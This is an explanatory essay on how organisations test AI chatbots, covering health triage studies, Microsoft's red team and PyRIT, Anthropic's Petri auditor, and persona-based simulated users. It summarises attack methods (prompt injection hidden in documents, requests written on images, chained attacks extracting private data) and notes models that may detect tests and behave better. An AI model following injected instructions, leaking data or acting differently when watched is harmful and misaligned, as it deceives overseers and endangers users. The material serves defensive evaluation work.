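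Clinicians found more serious problems in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the tool on 60 cases that clinicians wrote, covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, such as a different race or a relative who played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. With only 60 cases, this percentage depends heavily on which emergencies the clinicians chose.

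ChatGPT Health correctly handled stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), which a general tester might well try because many people know the signs. But it told patients whose breathing was about to fail, and those with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it named signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). A tester who tried only the well-known emergencies could have concluded that the tool was safe.

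In its announcement of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product, OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs in two years, and that their feedback informed training. Even this much review evidently did not prevent the failures in ChatGPT Health.

### Clinicians don't write like patients

A clinician may know which answers are dangerous but not how a frightened patient would ask the question. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* compares a patient who mentions "my morning pill for my nerves" with one who reports taking 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalised anxiety disorder. Both may be describing the same treatment, but a chatbot could handle the second message better.

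Test cases written by clinicians can make a chatbot look safer than it is. ChatGPT Health's triage advice was more accurate when cases included vital signs or lab results, according to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Clinicians routinely include these details when they write up a case, but someone with stomach pain at home may not even have a thermometer. Many of the published prompts from the Stanford-led study begin by saying the writer is a doctor, so they are better evidence about tools for hospital staff than about tools for patients.

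Patients also play down their symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but often withdrew the warning when the patient played down the symptoms without adding new medical facts. In tests for a deployment in Kenya, the warning was initially kept in only two of nine scenarios, but after revisions the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions both kept it in all nine. ChatGPT Health had a similar weakness. When relatives or friends minimised the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were about 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 4 to 37.

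The objection applies more to clinicians writing test messages than to clinicians judging the answers, and a hospital can give those jobs to different people. Patients, receptionists and other staff without medical training could write the messages in their own words, and clinicians could decide what a safe answer would be. Nurses who answer the hospital's telephone line may be good at both, since they hear every day how patients describe their symptoms and what they leave out.

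Clinicians can miss errors, especially when they are tired. Medical Economics reports on a study in which experienced physicians overlooked mistakes in messages that AI had drafted for patients. Possible explanations include excessive trust in the tool, heavy workloads and a tendency to accept a plausible answer without considering other diagnoses. Software can do some of the grading. Zakharov, Gil and colleagues at John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, used a language model to help score eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios, and people checked the results. A hospital could also test its reviewers by slipping answers with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

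## Microsoft's permanent internal red team

Employees who enter a contest or review a hospital chatbot usually have other jobs, but Microsoft also employs professional red-teamers to attack its AI systems. It set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first mainly to find conventional security flaws and inputs that could fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024.

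Microsoft's AI Red Team works independently of the groups that build the products, so its testers have less reason to go easy on a product that is about to launch. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the team tests the highest-risk systems before release, while product teams red-team their own work with tools and expert guidance. The AI Red Team only identifies risks and depends on the product teams to fix them.

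The team carried out 67 operations in 2024. These included tests of every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 operations for 2025, about 1.5 times as many. Microsoft's counts don't always agree. *PyRIT* (2024), which introduces one of the team's tools, claims more than 100 operations with that tool alone by October 2024, but Bullwinkel and colleagues counted just over 80 operations in total by then.

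Even at 100 operations a year, the red team leaves most products to other testers. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. If each operation covers about 1.25 products, as the earlier totals suggest, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5% of the number reviewed. The estimate is rough because the two periods overlap by just six months.

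A permanent team can take an attack that worked on one product and try it on the next. It also has time to build tools, retest products after a fix and study new kinds of attack. In 2025, for example, Microsoft's team developed its expertise in memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a system to remember false information and use it later. A contest brings in more people with fresh ideas, but much of what they learn is lost unless the organisers write it down.

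### How the team describes an attack

The team describes each possible failure under a fixed set of headings. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this set a threat-model ontology and apply it to five of the team's operations. In one, the team tested an application that used generative AI to process video and contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video files.

| Part | Meaning | In the video case |
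|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete product under test | The video application |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method for each stage, and the steps needed to repeat it | Scan the services behind the application, send a malicious file, and look for internal details in the response |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Outsiders could trick the server into sending requests for them |
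| Impact | The harm that could follow | An attacker could reach internal resources and gain extra privileges |

The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage from any future flaw. The testers used ordinary security skills to find the problem, which someone who only typed messages to the AI would have missed.

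Where possible, the team names tactics and techniques using ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The shared terms make it easier to compare operations on very different products.

The team recommends starting with impact, which comes last in the table, and working backwards. For the returns chatbot, the testers might start with "the shop refunds goods it never got back". They would then look for every way to cause that result, including a false story in the chat, a hostile note in the returns form and a flaw in the refund software. If they started with a favourite jailbreak instead, they might find only a minor problem, such as a way to make the chatbot swear.

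The team imitates both hostile actors and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, though the security vocabulary fits ordinary users less well. In a case about a user in distress, Bullwinkel and colleagues list role-playing under "defense evasion". That label describes the tester's method better than the user's behaviour, since a distressed person isn't trying to evade anything.

### Choosing what to test

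Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations. Three help a team decide where to look: testers should understand what a system can do and where people will use it, go beyond safety benchmarks, and look for old security flaws as well as new ones.

A model's abilities affect which attacks are worth trying. Large models can often read instructions in base64, a code that turns data into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A small model may not understand base64, so testing it with coded instructions would probably waste time. When the team tested the Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. The team suggests this ability may also make a model easier to jailbreak, but gives no success rates by model size.

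How much harm a failure can do depends on the setting. A model that invents a detail may improve a story, but the same model could lead to the wrong treatment if it invents one while summarising a patient's medical records.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test that went beyond benchmarks by checking whether a recent language model could run a telephone-style scam. A tester wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be hurt and described some persuasion techniques. The team then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The testers had to think through a whole criminal scheme and assemble it from available parts. They report no trial on real people, so it is unclear how persuasive the scammer would have been.

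Connecting a language model to other software adds new security problems to the old ones. Outside researchers showed that an eavesdropper could infer private conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the length of each small piece of text, which was visible even though the replies were encrypted. The flaw was in how the system sent its replies, so retraining the model would not have helped.

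In several operations, the team has also hidden instructions in documents to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that developers should assume a model that reads untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has been given. For the returns chatbot, this would mean never giving it another customer's address, because an instruction to keep the address secret would not be enough.

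### Simple attacks often suffice

Academic researchers often attack AI models using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the output. A program can use them to search for an input that produces the answer an attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well, and sometimes better.

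Part of their evidence comes from an outside study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an AI phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping images, covering parts of them and stretching logos.

The team had similar success with a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on top of an image. Finding this mostly took persistence and a willingness to try a variety of techniques, even crude ones, on both types of input.

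Testers can also combine simple attacks. In one operation, they used prompts in a less common language to find the names of a product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to get the model to write a script that called those functions. When they ran the script, it extracted private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, but had to understand how the product's parts worked together.

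These examples show that simple attacks can succeed, but the paper doesn't report how often simple and gradient-based attacks worked on the same products. The phishing study also concerned a different kind of AI system. A stronger argument is that attackers have little reason to spend more on a complicated method while a simple one works.

That argument also limits the lesson, because attackers may find harder attacks worthwhile once developers have blocked the easy ones. Microsoft has prepared for both kinds. By 2025, it had expanded Prompt Shields, its filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections, to detect gradient-based attacks on text.

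People with no training in machine learning seem able to find serious flaws, which is encouraging for companies choosing testers. Two of Salesforce's seven prize-winners were a policy manager and a communications lead.

### What PyRIT automates

At more than one operation a week, the team can't do all its testing by hand. It built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, to take over much of the repetitive work and released it free in February 2024. A tester chooses a goal, and the software can help with each stage of the attack:

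1. It supplies starting prompts from stored collections.
2. It converts them into other forms, for example by encoding or rewording them.
3. It sends them to the system under test. For longer attacks, it can use the system's replies to decide what to send next.
4. It scores the replies, using a language model or another method.

If testers had 50 false stories to try on the returns chatbot, with six versions of each story and ten attempts at each version, PyRIT would run 3,000 conversations. The repeated attempts help testers decide what to fix first, since a story that works nine times out of ten probably needs a fix sooner than one that works once.

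This resembles Salesforce's fuzzai, which also rewords attacks and grades the results. PyRIT can also use a language model as the attacker. Many models would refuse to write attacks, so Microsoft uses versions of powerful models, such as GPT-4, that lack the usual safeguards. A company without access to a similar model may get weaker attacks from the same software.

PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through a model but does not natively run agents or their tools, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. Testers would need another way to check whether the returns chatbot had actually sent a gift card.

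In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT and lets engineers test an agent while they are developing it. Engineers describe a scenario, connect the test to the agent and check what happens, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* adds that the tests can run automatically every time someone changes the code. If the red team finds that a certain story gets an agent to issue a wrongful refund, the engineers can turn it into a permanent test. This lets many products benefit from the specialist team's work, although such tests are no better than a benchmark at finding new kinds of failure.

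Automatic scoring is a weaker point. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models can reliably do simple jobs such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about dangerous weapons. In its 2026 report, Microsoft acknowledges "significant validity gaps" both in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of AI models as judges. Running thousands of conversations does not correct errors that the scorer makes repeatedly.

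### Judgements that still need people

People have to decide which harms matter, invent attacks that combine several parts of a system, and recognise harms that nobody has defined. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people involved when a judgement depends on expert knowledge, culture or emotion.

In several operations, the red team had to call in specialists because neither its members nor a language model could assess the content. Microsoft's product teams also use outside specialists. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, a service for personal health questions, in May 2026, more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate it, as did members of the public.

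Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The company had done the models' later training, including safety training, only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. This suggests that a company may not need to repeat every test in every major language. However, it provides little evidence about languages with much less training data, or about remarks that are harmless in one country and inflammatory in another.

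In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argued that no single internal team can fully replicate the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that some tests require. The company gave money to 18 university labs and began building a network of outside specialists. One of the labs, at New York University, received $25,000 (NYU, 2026). The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs do not have to test Microsoft's products.

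To study emotional harms, testers played people in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. One character had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and a third talked about self-harm. The testers had to play these roles convincingly and judge how a reply might affect someone in that state. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how the chatbot responded or how often it failed. The main result was a set of guidelines, which the team was still writing with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines would give testers scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and descriptions of possible harms by severity.

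This kind of work can also harm the testers, who may read large amounts of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to let testers step away when necessary and to provide mental health support. This is especially important for a permanent team, whose members are exposed to such material for much longer than contest participants.

Another case shows why these harms are hard to measure. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team had to think of ordinary prompts that did not specify anyone's gender but could bring out a stereotype, such as a secretary talking to a boss. The testers then generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand.

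The paper lists bias as the weakness and shows four sample images, but it doesn't include the counts. Fifty images would be enough to reveal a strong pattern. If 45 of them showed a female secretary, the generator's true rate for that prompt would probably lie between about 79% and 96%. The developers still wouldn't know from that number why the generator did this, whether similar prompts would have the same effect, or what rate would be acceptable. By contrast, engineers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and agree on how serious it is.

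Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that every AI incident it handled in 2024 involved deliberate misuse. But someone who gets a stereotyped picture or a cold reply to news of a death may not report it, so a list of incidents is a poor guide to how often these failures happen.

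### Why the work never ends

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that better engineering alone can't make an AI system completely safe. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. Safety training can make such a prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. On its own, the result has limited practical importance, because the prompt may be too long for the product to accept or too hard for anyone to find.

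"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" therefore argues that companies should make attacks take more effort than they are worth. A thief who can get an £80 gift card out of the returns chatbot in ten minutes has good reason to try, but most thieves will look elsewhere if it takes three days.

This reasoning works less well when attackers share their methods. If one person spends three days finding a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, everyone else can use it in a minute. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely online. Some attackers want to cause harm or embarrass a company and may not care whether the attack makes money.

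To make systems harder to attack, the team recommends repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, as Microsoft did with the Phi-3 models. Because a fix can create a new risk, the team suggests that having attackers and defenders work together continually may be better than a single round of red-teaming. It also thinks regulation could help by requiring stronger security and deterring attackers.

Microsoft's 2026 report gives a more detailed example from the developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator the company launched in autumn 2025. They first attacked the model without its external safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, attacked it again and added more detectors for the remaining failures. A public benchmark led to further checks.

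Finally, the developers looked at child safety and found that the model might add children to a scene, such as people jumping on a trampoline, when the prompt did not mention them. They made the filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless images. Microsoft accepted this because the risk was serious, but it doesn't say how many harmless images the filter blocked or give a failure rate for any round.

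Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will become much less dangerous, as buffer overflows have. A buffer overflow is an old type of flaw in which a program writes more data than a section of memory can hold. Engineers have not eliminated these flaws, but they have reduced the danger with several layers of protection. The comparison may be optimistic, because some programming languages prevent most buffer overflows automatically, while language models still have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text. Microsoft says that people still reported prompt injection frequently in 2025, and that reports about agents that write code grew notably.

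### What Microsoft leaves out

The testers themselves chose the five cases from more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give a failure rate for any product or say how many operations found a serious flaw. They report a specific fix only for the video application. They don't say whether a finding ever delayed a launch, or which flaws came to light after the team had tested a product. They also don't give the team's size or budget, so another company can't use the paper to estimate the cost of a similar team.

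Microsoft's later reports mostly update the number of operations, which measures how busy the team is but not how well it works. In one example they give, from 2026, the team helped identify the main risks of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. These included jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and mistakes. The product's developers then ran their own tests and made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing content, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but doesn't say what it compared the results with.

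The Microsoft Security Response Center provides some information about flaws in released products by investigating reports from outside researchers and others. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. The remaining 60% or so, at least 360 cases, fell into categories such as leaked information and harmful AI output. Some of these may have involved products the red team never tested.

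Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log, the record a company would check after a break-in. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The company does not say whether its red team had tested Copilot's logging before release.

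## People and bots that play different users

The Microsoft testers who played a bereaved user were using a persona, a written description of a user's age, aims, knowledge, mood and language. With a persona, testers type things they wouldn't type as themselves. An engineer who writes tidy English may never find out how a chatbot responds to someone who switches to Hindi halfway through a sentence. Both employees and language models can play these parts. Models are cheaper to run in large numbers but less like real users.

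### Salesforce's trust testing

Salesforce used personas to look for bias in Agentforce for Service, its AI agent for customer service. Salesforce calls the method trust testing. It recruited employees from around the world through its Equality Groups, looking for a mix of cultures, languages and professions, and included people with disabilities. The employees wrote detailed personas and then talked to the agent in character. The personas included a teacher from India who moves between English and Hindi and a non-binary software engineer working in Japan.

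The testers found that the agent responded inconsistently to different English dialects, cultural references and statements about identity. Salesforce says it then improved how the agent handles regional English and conversations that mix languages. It also changed how the agent responds when someone mentions a "partner" rather than a "spouse". The company doesn't say how many people took part, how often the agent failed or how much the changes helped.

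Salesforce argues that personas avoid treating one employee as the representative of a whole group, but whether they do depends on who writes them. If someone who has never lived in India writes the persona of the bilingual Indian teacher, the test may show only how the agent handles that person's idea of such a teacher. Salesforce says its testers drew on their own experience, which should help, but it doesn't say how closely they kept to that experience.

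A detailed persona also makes bias harder to prove. If the teacher gets a worse answer than an American manager, the cause could be the Hindi, the job or the tester's phrasing. To find the cause, the tester would need to repeat the request several times, changing one detail at a time. Trust testing is therefore better for noticing possible bias than for measuring it.

Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* lists employee trust testing among its current practices, alongside red-teaming, hackathons and bug bounties.

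### Meta's contractors posing as teenagers

In June 2026, WIRED reported on a much larger exercise, in which hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers to test chatbots made by Meta's rivals. According to Mint's summary of the investigation, the Meta contractor Covalen ran the project under the name "Cannes". Workers created accounts with false ages, sent text and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025, and the project was still active in April 2026.

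*Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) describes one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts that WIRED saw. Hundreds concerned suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis, though the imitation was not always convincing. One supposed high school student asked where to "get a cocaine", and the chatbot refused. That refusal is weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a real teenager who phrased the request more naturally.

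The work upset some of the people doing it. One former contractor told WIRED, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Another said workers feared a chatbot might respond with sexual material about children, which they would then have created or saved.

Character.AI said it had not authorised the testing and that the testing broke its terms. Google had not authorised it either, but said Gemini seemed to have followed its safety policies on the sample prompts WIRED supplied. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Meta called such testing "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it does not train its models on competitors' responses. The Decoder notes that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data.

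Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts. She thought a large set of youth-safety prompts could help people compare chatbots, but she also thought the secrecy, scale and fake child accounts went beyond normal practice. A company that tests its own chatbot doesn't need a rival's permission, but it still has to decide who will read thousands of messages about self-harm. A bot can write the messages, but people will probably have to read some of the replies.

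### How a persona test bot works

A persona test bot is a language model that plays a user and talks to the tool under test. The shop with the returns chatbot could build one in seven steps:

1. **Write the persona.** It should describe how the user writes and what they know, as well as who they are. "Aged 71" changes little unless the card also says that he has no order number and gets impatient.
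2. **Give the bot a hidden goal.** The chatbot never sees the goal. It can be an attack, such as getting a refund without returning the goods, or an ordinary request that happens to conflict with the rules.
3. **Run the conversation.** The bot reads its card and writes an opening message. A program passes only that message to the chatbot, adds the reply to the bot's copy of the conversation, and asks the bot for its next message.
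4. **Stop.** The conversation ends when the user gets what he wants, gives up or reaches a limit on messages. A low limit saves money but hides failures that take longer to appear.
5. **Grade.** Another language model reads the conversation and answers a written question about it. Ordinary software can check the order records.
6. **Remove duplicates.** If 40 personas get a refund by claiming that the courier has already collected the parcel, the shop has found one flaw, and its engineers need only a few examples.
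7. **Have people review the results.** They check the reported failures and a sample of the conversations that passed.

Here is an invented card for a user who means no harm.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Frank, 71, a retired bus driver |
| Knowledge | Rarely shops online and has no order number |
| Style | Short messages with little punctuation; impatient |
| Situation | His daughter Carol bought him a kettle, and it leaks |
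| Facts to give if asked | Carol's full name and phone number |
| Hidden goal | Get the refund paid to his own card |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the refund is agreed, when Frank gives up, or after ten messages |

The bot, playing Frank, opens with "kettle leaks want my money back". The chatbot apologises and asks for the order number. Frank replies "dont have one my daughter got it", so the chatbot asks for her name and phone number. It finds the order and asks whether this is the kettle delivered to 14 Mill Lane on 3 May. Frank says he supposes so and asks for the money on his own card. The chatbot explains that it can refund only the card used to pay, and that his daughter, Carol, needs to start the return from her account. Frank writes "fine ill ring her", and the conversation ends.

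The grader checks whether the chatbot paid or promised a refund that breaks the shop's rules. It marks "no" and quotes the chatbot's refusal. The order records also show no payment, so the conversation passes.

A human reviewer changes the result to a fail because the chatbot gave Carol's address to someone who had supplied only her name and phone number. An abusive former partner could have supplied both. Frank never asked for the address, and the grader's question didn't mention addresses. The shop should add a question about private data to the grading of every conversation, whatever the hidden goal.

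### Petri, a tester that talks for many turns

Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, runs this kind of loop with fewer instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes its three parts: an auditor model that invents a situation and plays everyone in it, a target model under test, and a judge model that grades the conversation. The auditor can also make up software tools and their results, so the target may appear to be handling a real order for a shop that doesn't exist.

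Each test starts with a seed instruction, which tells the auditor what to look for. Petri 2.0 came with 181 of them, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). The auditor can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which a human customer can't do. That makes it better at finding failures but less useful for estimating how often customers would encounter them.

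*AuditBench* (2026) shows how quickly conversations accumulate. It used Petri to run 106 seed instructions three times each on every model, with up to 15 turns per conversation, producing about 318 conversations per model. The judge scored them for concerning and bizarre behaviour. Only the 50 highest-scoring conversations were investigated further, so a failure that the judge scored too low would have been left out.

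Removing duplicates can be simple. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), an auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers deleted identical prompts and kept the 50 that the judge rated most concerning. Deleting identical text would not catch 30 rewordings of the same trick, so the shop would still need a person or another model to group them.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested whether Petri's scores are meaningful by comparing ordinary models with versions altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. It repeated each test ten times. When the pairing of auditor and judge was reliable, a randomly chosen result from an altered model had a higher "concerning" score than one from an ordinary model more than 99% of the time. This is an easy test, because the altered models should behave very differently from ordinary ones. It doesn't show that Petri could detect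 a small decline between two versions of a returns chatbot.

The same paper notes that Petri's developers found absolute scores unstable but relative ones informative. A company can therefore use Petri to check whether a new version of its chatbot is worse than the last one, provided everything else stays the same, but not to tell its board that the chatbot fails 3% of the time. Petri's developers also found that weaker auditors do worse, so a clean result may mean only that the auditor was too weak to find the problems.

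A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Oddly tidy records in an invented shop, for example, could reveal the test. Some developers try to prevent this by giving the auditor outside material to make its scenarios more realistic.

### Why 1,500 conversations are not coverage

Bots make it easy to run a large number of test conversations. If the shop writes 20 personas and 15 goals and runs each combination in five languages, it gets 20 × 15 × 5 = 1,500 conversations. These could still have poor coverage, meaning that they examine very little of the range of possible failures.

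The grid covers only the cases somebody included. If none of the 15 goals involves a photo of a damaged parcel, the shop's 1,500 conversations won't test how the tool handles one. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a teenager with no bank account trying to change the card on a business order.

The shop also tries each combination only once, so it would probably miss a failure that happens one time in ten. Running every combination ten times would take 15,000 conversations.

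The average across the grid can also be misleading because it gives every language equal weight. Suppose the chatbot fails 30% of the time in Welsh and 1% of the time in each of the other four languages, so the grid average is 6.8%. If only 1% of customers write in Welsh, the failure rate across all customers is about 1.3%. The shop should report the Welsh result separately, since both averages are far below the failure rate for Welsh speakers.

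A more useful report would list the goals, languages and types of user that the shop tested, how many times it ran each, and what it left out. The shop should also check that the 20 personas behave differently. One language model wrote all their messages, so they may behave much alike despite having different names and ages.

### Whether personas find more failures

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, tested whether personas make automated attacks more successful or more varied. They started with RainbowPlus, an existing program that has a language model rewrite harmful requests using different attack styles, such as misspelling. They then told the model to rewrite each request as a particular person would.

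Two of the personas were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, the program generated a new persona to suit each request, scored its fit, and kept it if it scored at least as well as the current one. Each condition used up to 150 starting requests and produced 2,000 rewritten prompts.

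The first experiment attacked only GPT-4o, which also wrote the attacks and judged the answers. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The variety score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Variety | Success, six models (2026) | Variety |
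|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The expert personas clearly helped. The two fixed ordinary-user personas seemed to help a little in 2025, but across six models they did slightly worse than no persona at all. Invented ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts in both experiments but did little to improve success.

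The cause may be instructions more than identity. The expert personas included a motive and a set of skills, which partly specified how the language model should attack. The historical revisionist set requests in the past, such as the 1920s, and "historical scenarios" was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues suggest that motives raise the success rate, while details such as age, job and family raise variety. The results fit that explanation, but they did not vary those details one at a time.

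The variety score counts words, so a hundred different ways of asking for the same illegal weapon would score as varied. The experiments used single prompts rather than conversations, and every starting request was harmful, so they can't show whether a persona like Frank would uncover the failures that honest customers run into. In the 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues say that their method does not realistically imitate people with the personas' backgrounds, and that the personas can be stereotypes.

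Personas may be more useful when people write them. In a study in the 2026 paper, 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI first rewrote prompts by hand, then used RainbowPlus-style categories, and finally wrote personas for the software to use. Ten of them wrote at least one persona based on themselves, usually including hobbies and background. When they invented someone else, they gave the character skills, as with a spy who speaks three languages.

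People who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to ask for harmful things. One said it "felt too close and I kept pulling back". A company that wants its staff to test aggressively should probably have them write about a fictional person, while staff testing for everyday failures may do better writing as themselves.

Every participant found some of the prompts the software wrote from their personas surprising. One participant had described a product designer, and the software wrote a prompt in which the designer complained about time spent on accessibility and asked for a speech against the needs of disabled people. The model wrote the speech. But everyone used the personas last, after about 20 minutes of practice with the other two methods, so the study can't show that personas made them better attackers.

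### How simulated users differ from real ones

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger studies published in early 2026 used τ-bench, a public test in which an AI agent handles airline or shop customers and software checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. GPT-5.2 was the agent in the main comparison. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table gives the share of customer messages that showed each behaviour. The simulated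 figures from Zhou and colleagues are for GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Behaviour | Simulated | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Very short message | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expression of uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
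| Question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

The bots were too polite and articulate. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase, where a person would write that she needs help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, the bots tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain. The bots were also too alike, whereas people varied a lot. Nigerian participants, for example, asked questions in only 4.3% of their messages, less than half the human average.

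Cooperative customers make an agent look better. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its completion rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did. The rate was lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the instructions rather than to greater realism.

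Test results also depend on which model plays the user. In the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the same agent completed 67.0% of shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its test bot between two rounds of testing could mistake the resulting difference for an improvement in its product.

A simulated average can also look right by accident. The 18 tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The rate was 50.6% with white American speakers of standard English, but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 33.4% among those aged 55 or over. A company that relied on the bots would have been roughly right about the agent's success rate with the white speakers but would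 have greatly overestimated it with the Black speakers.

Even for speakers of standard English, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points within each level of difficulty. The gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It was 18.9 points both for young AAVE speakers and for young Indian participants.

Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time would still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). American participants completed 30.8% of the tasks in the "never completed" group, probably in part because the agent had failed some of those tasks by chance in the simulated runs. This doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups of participants did the same tasks.

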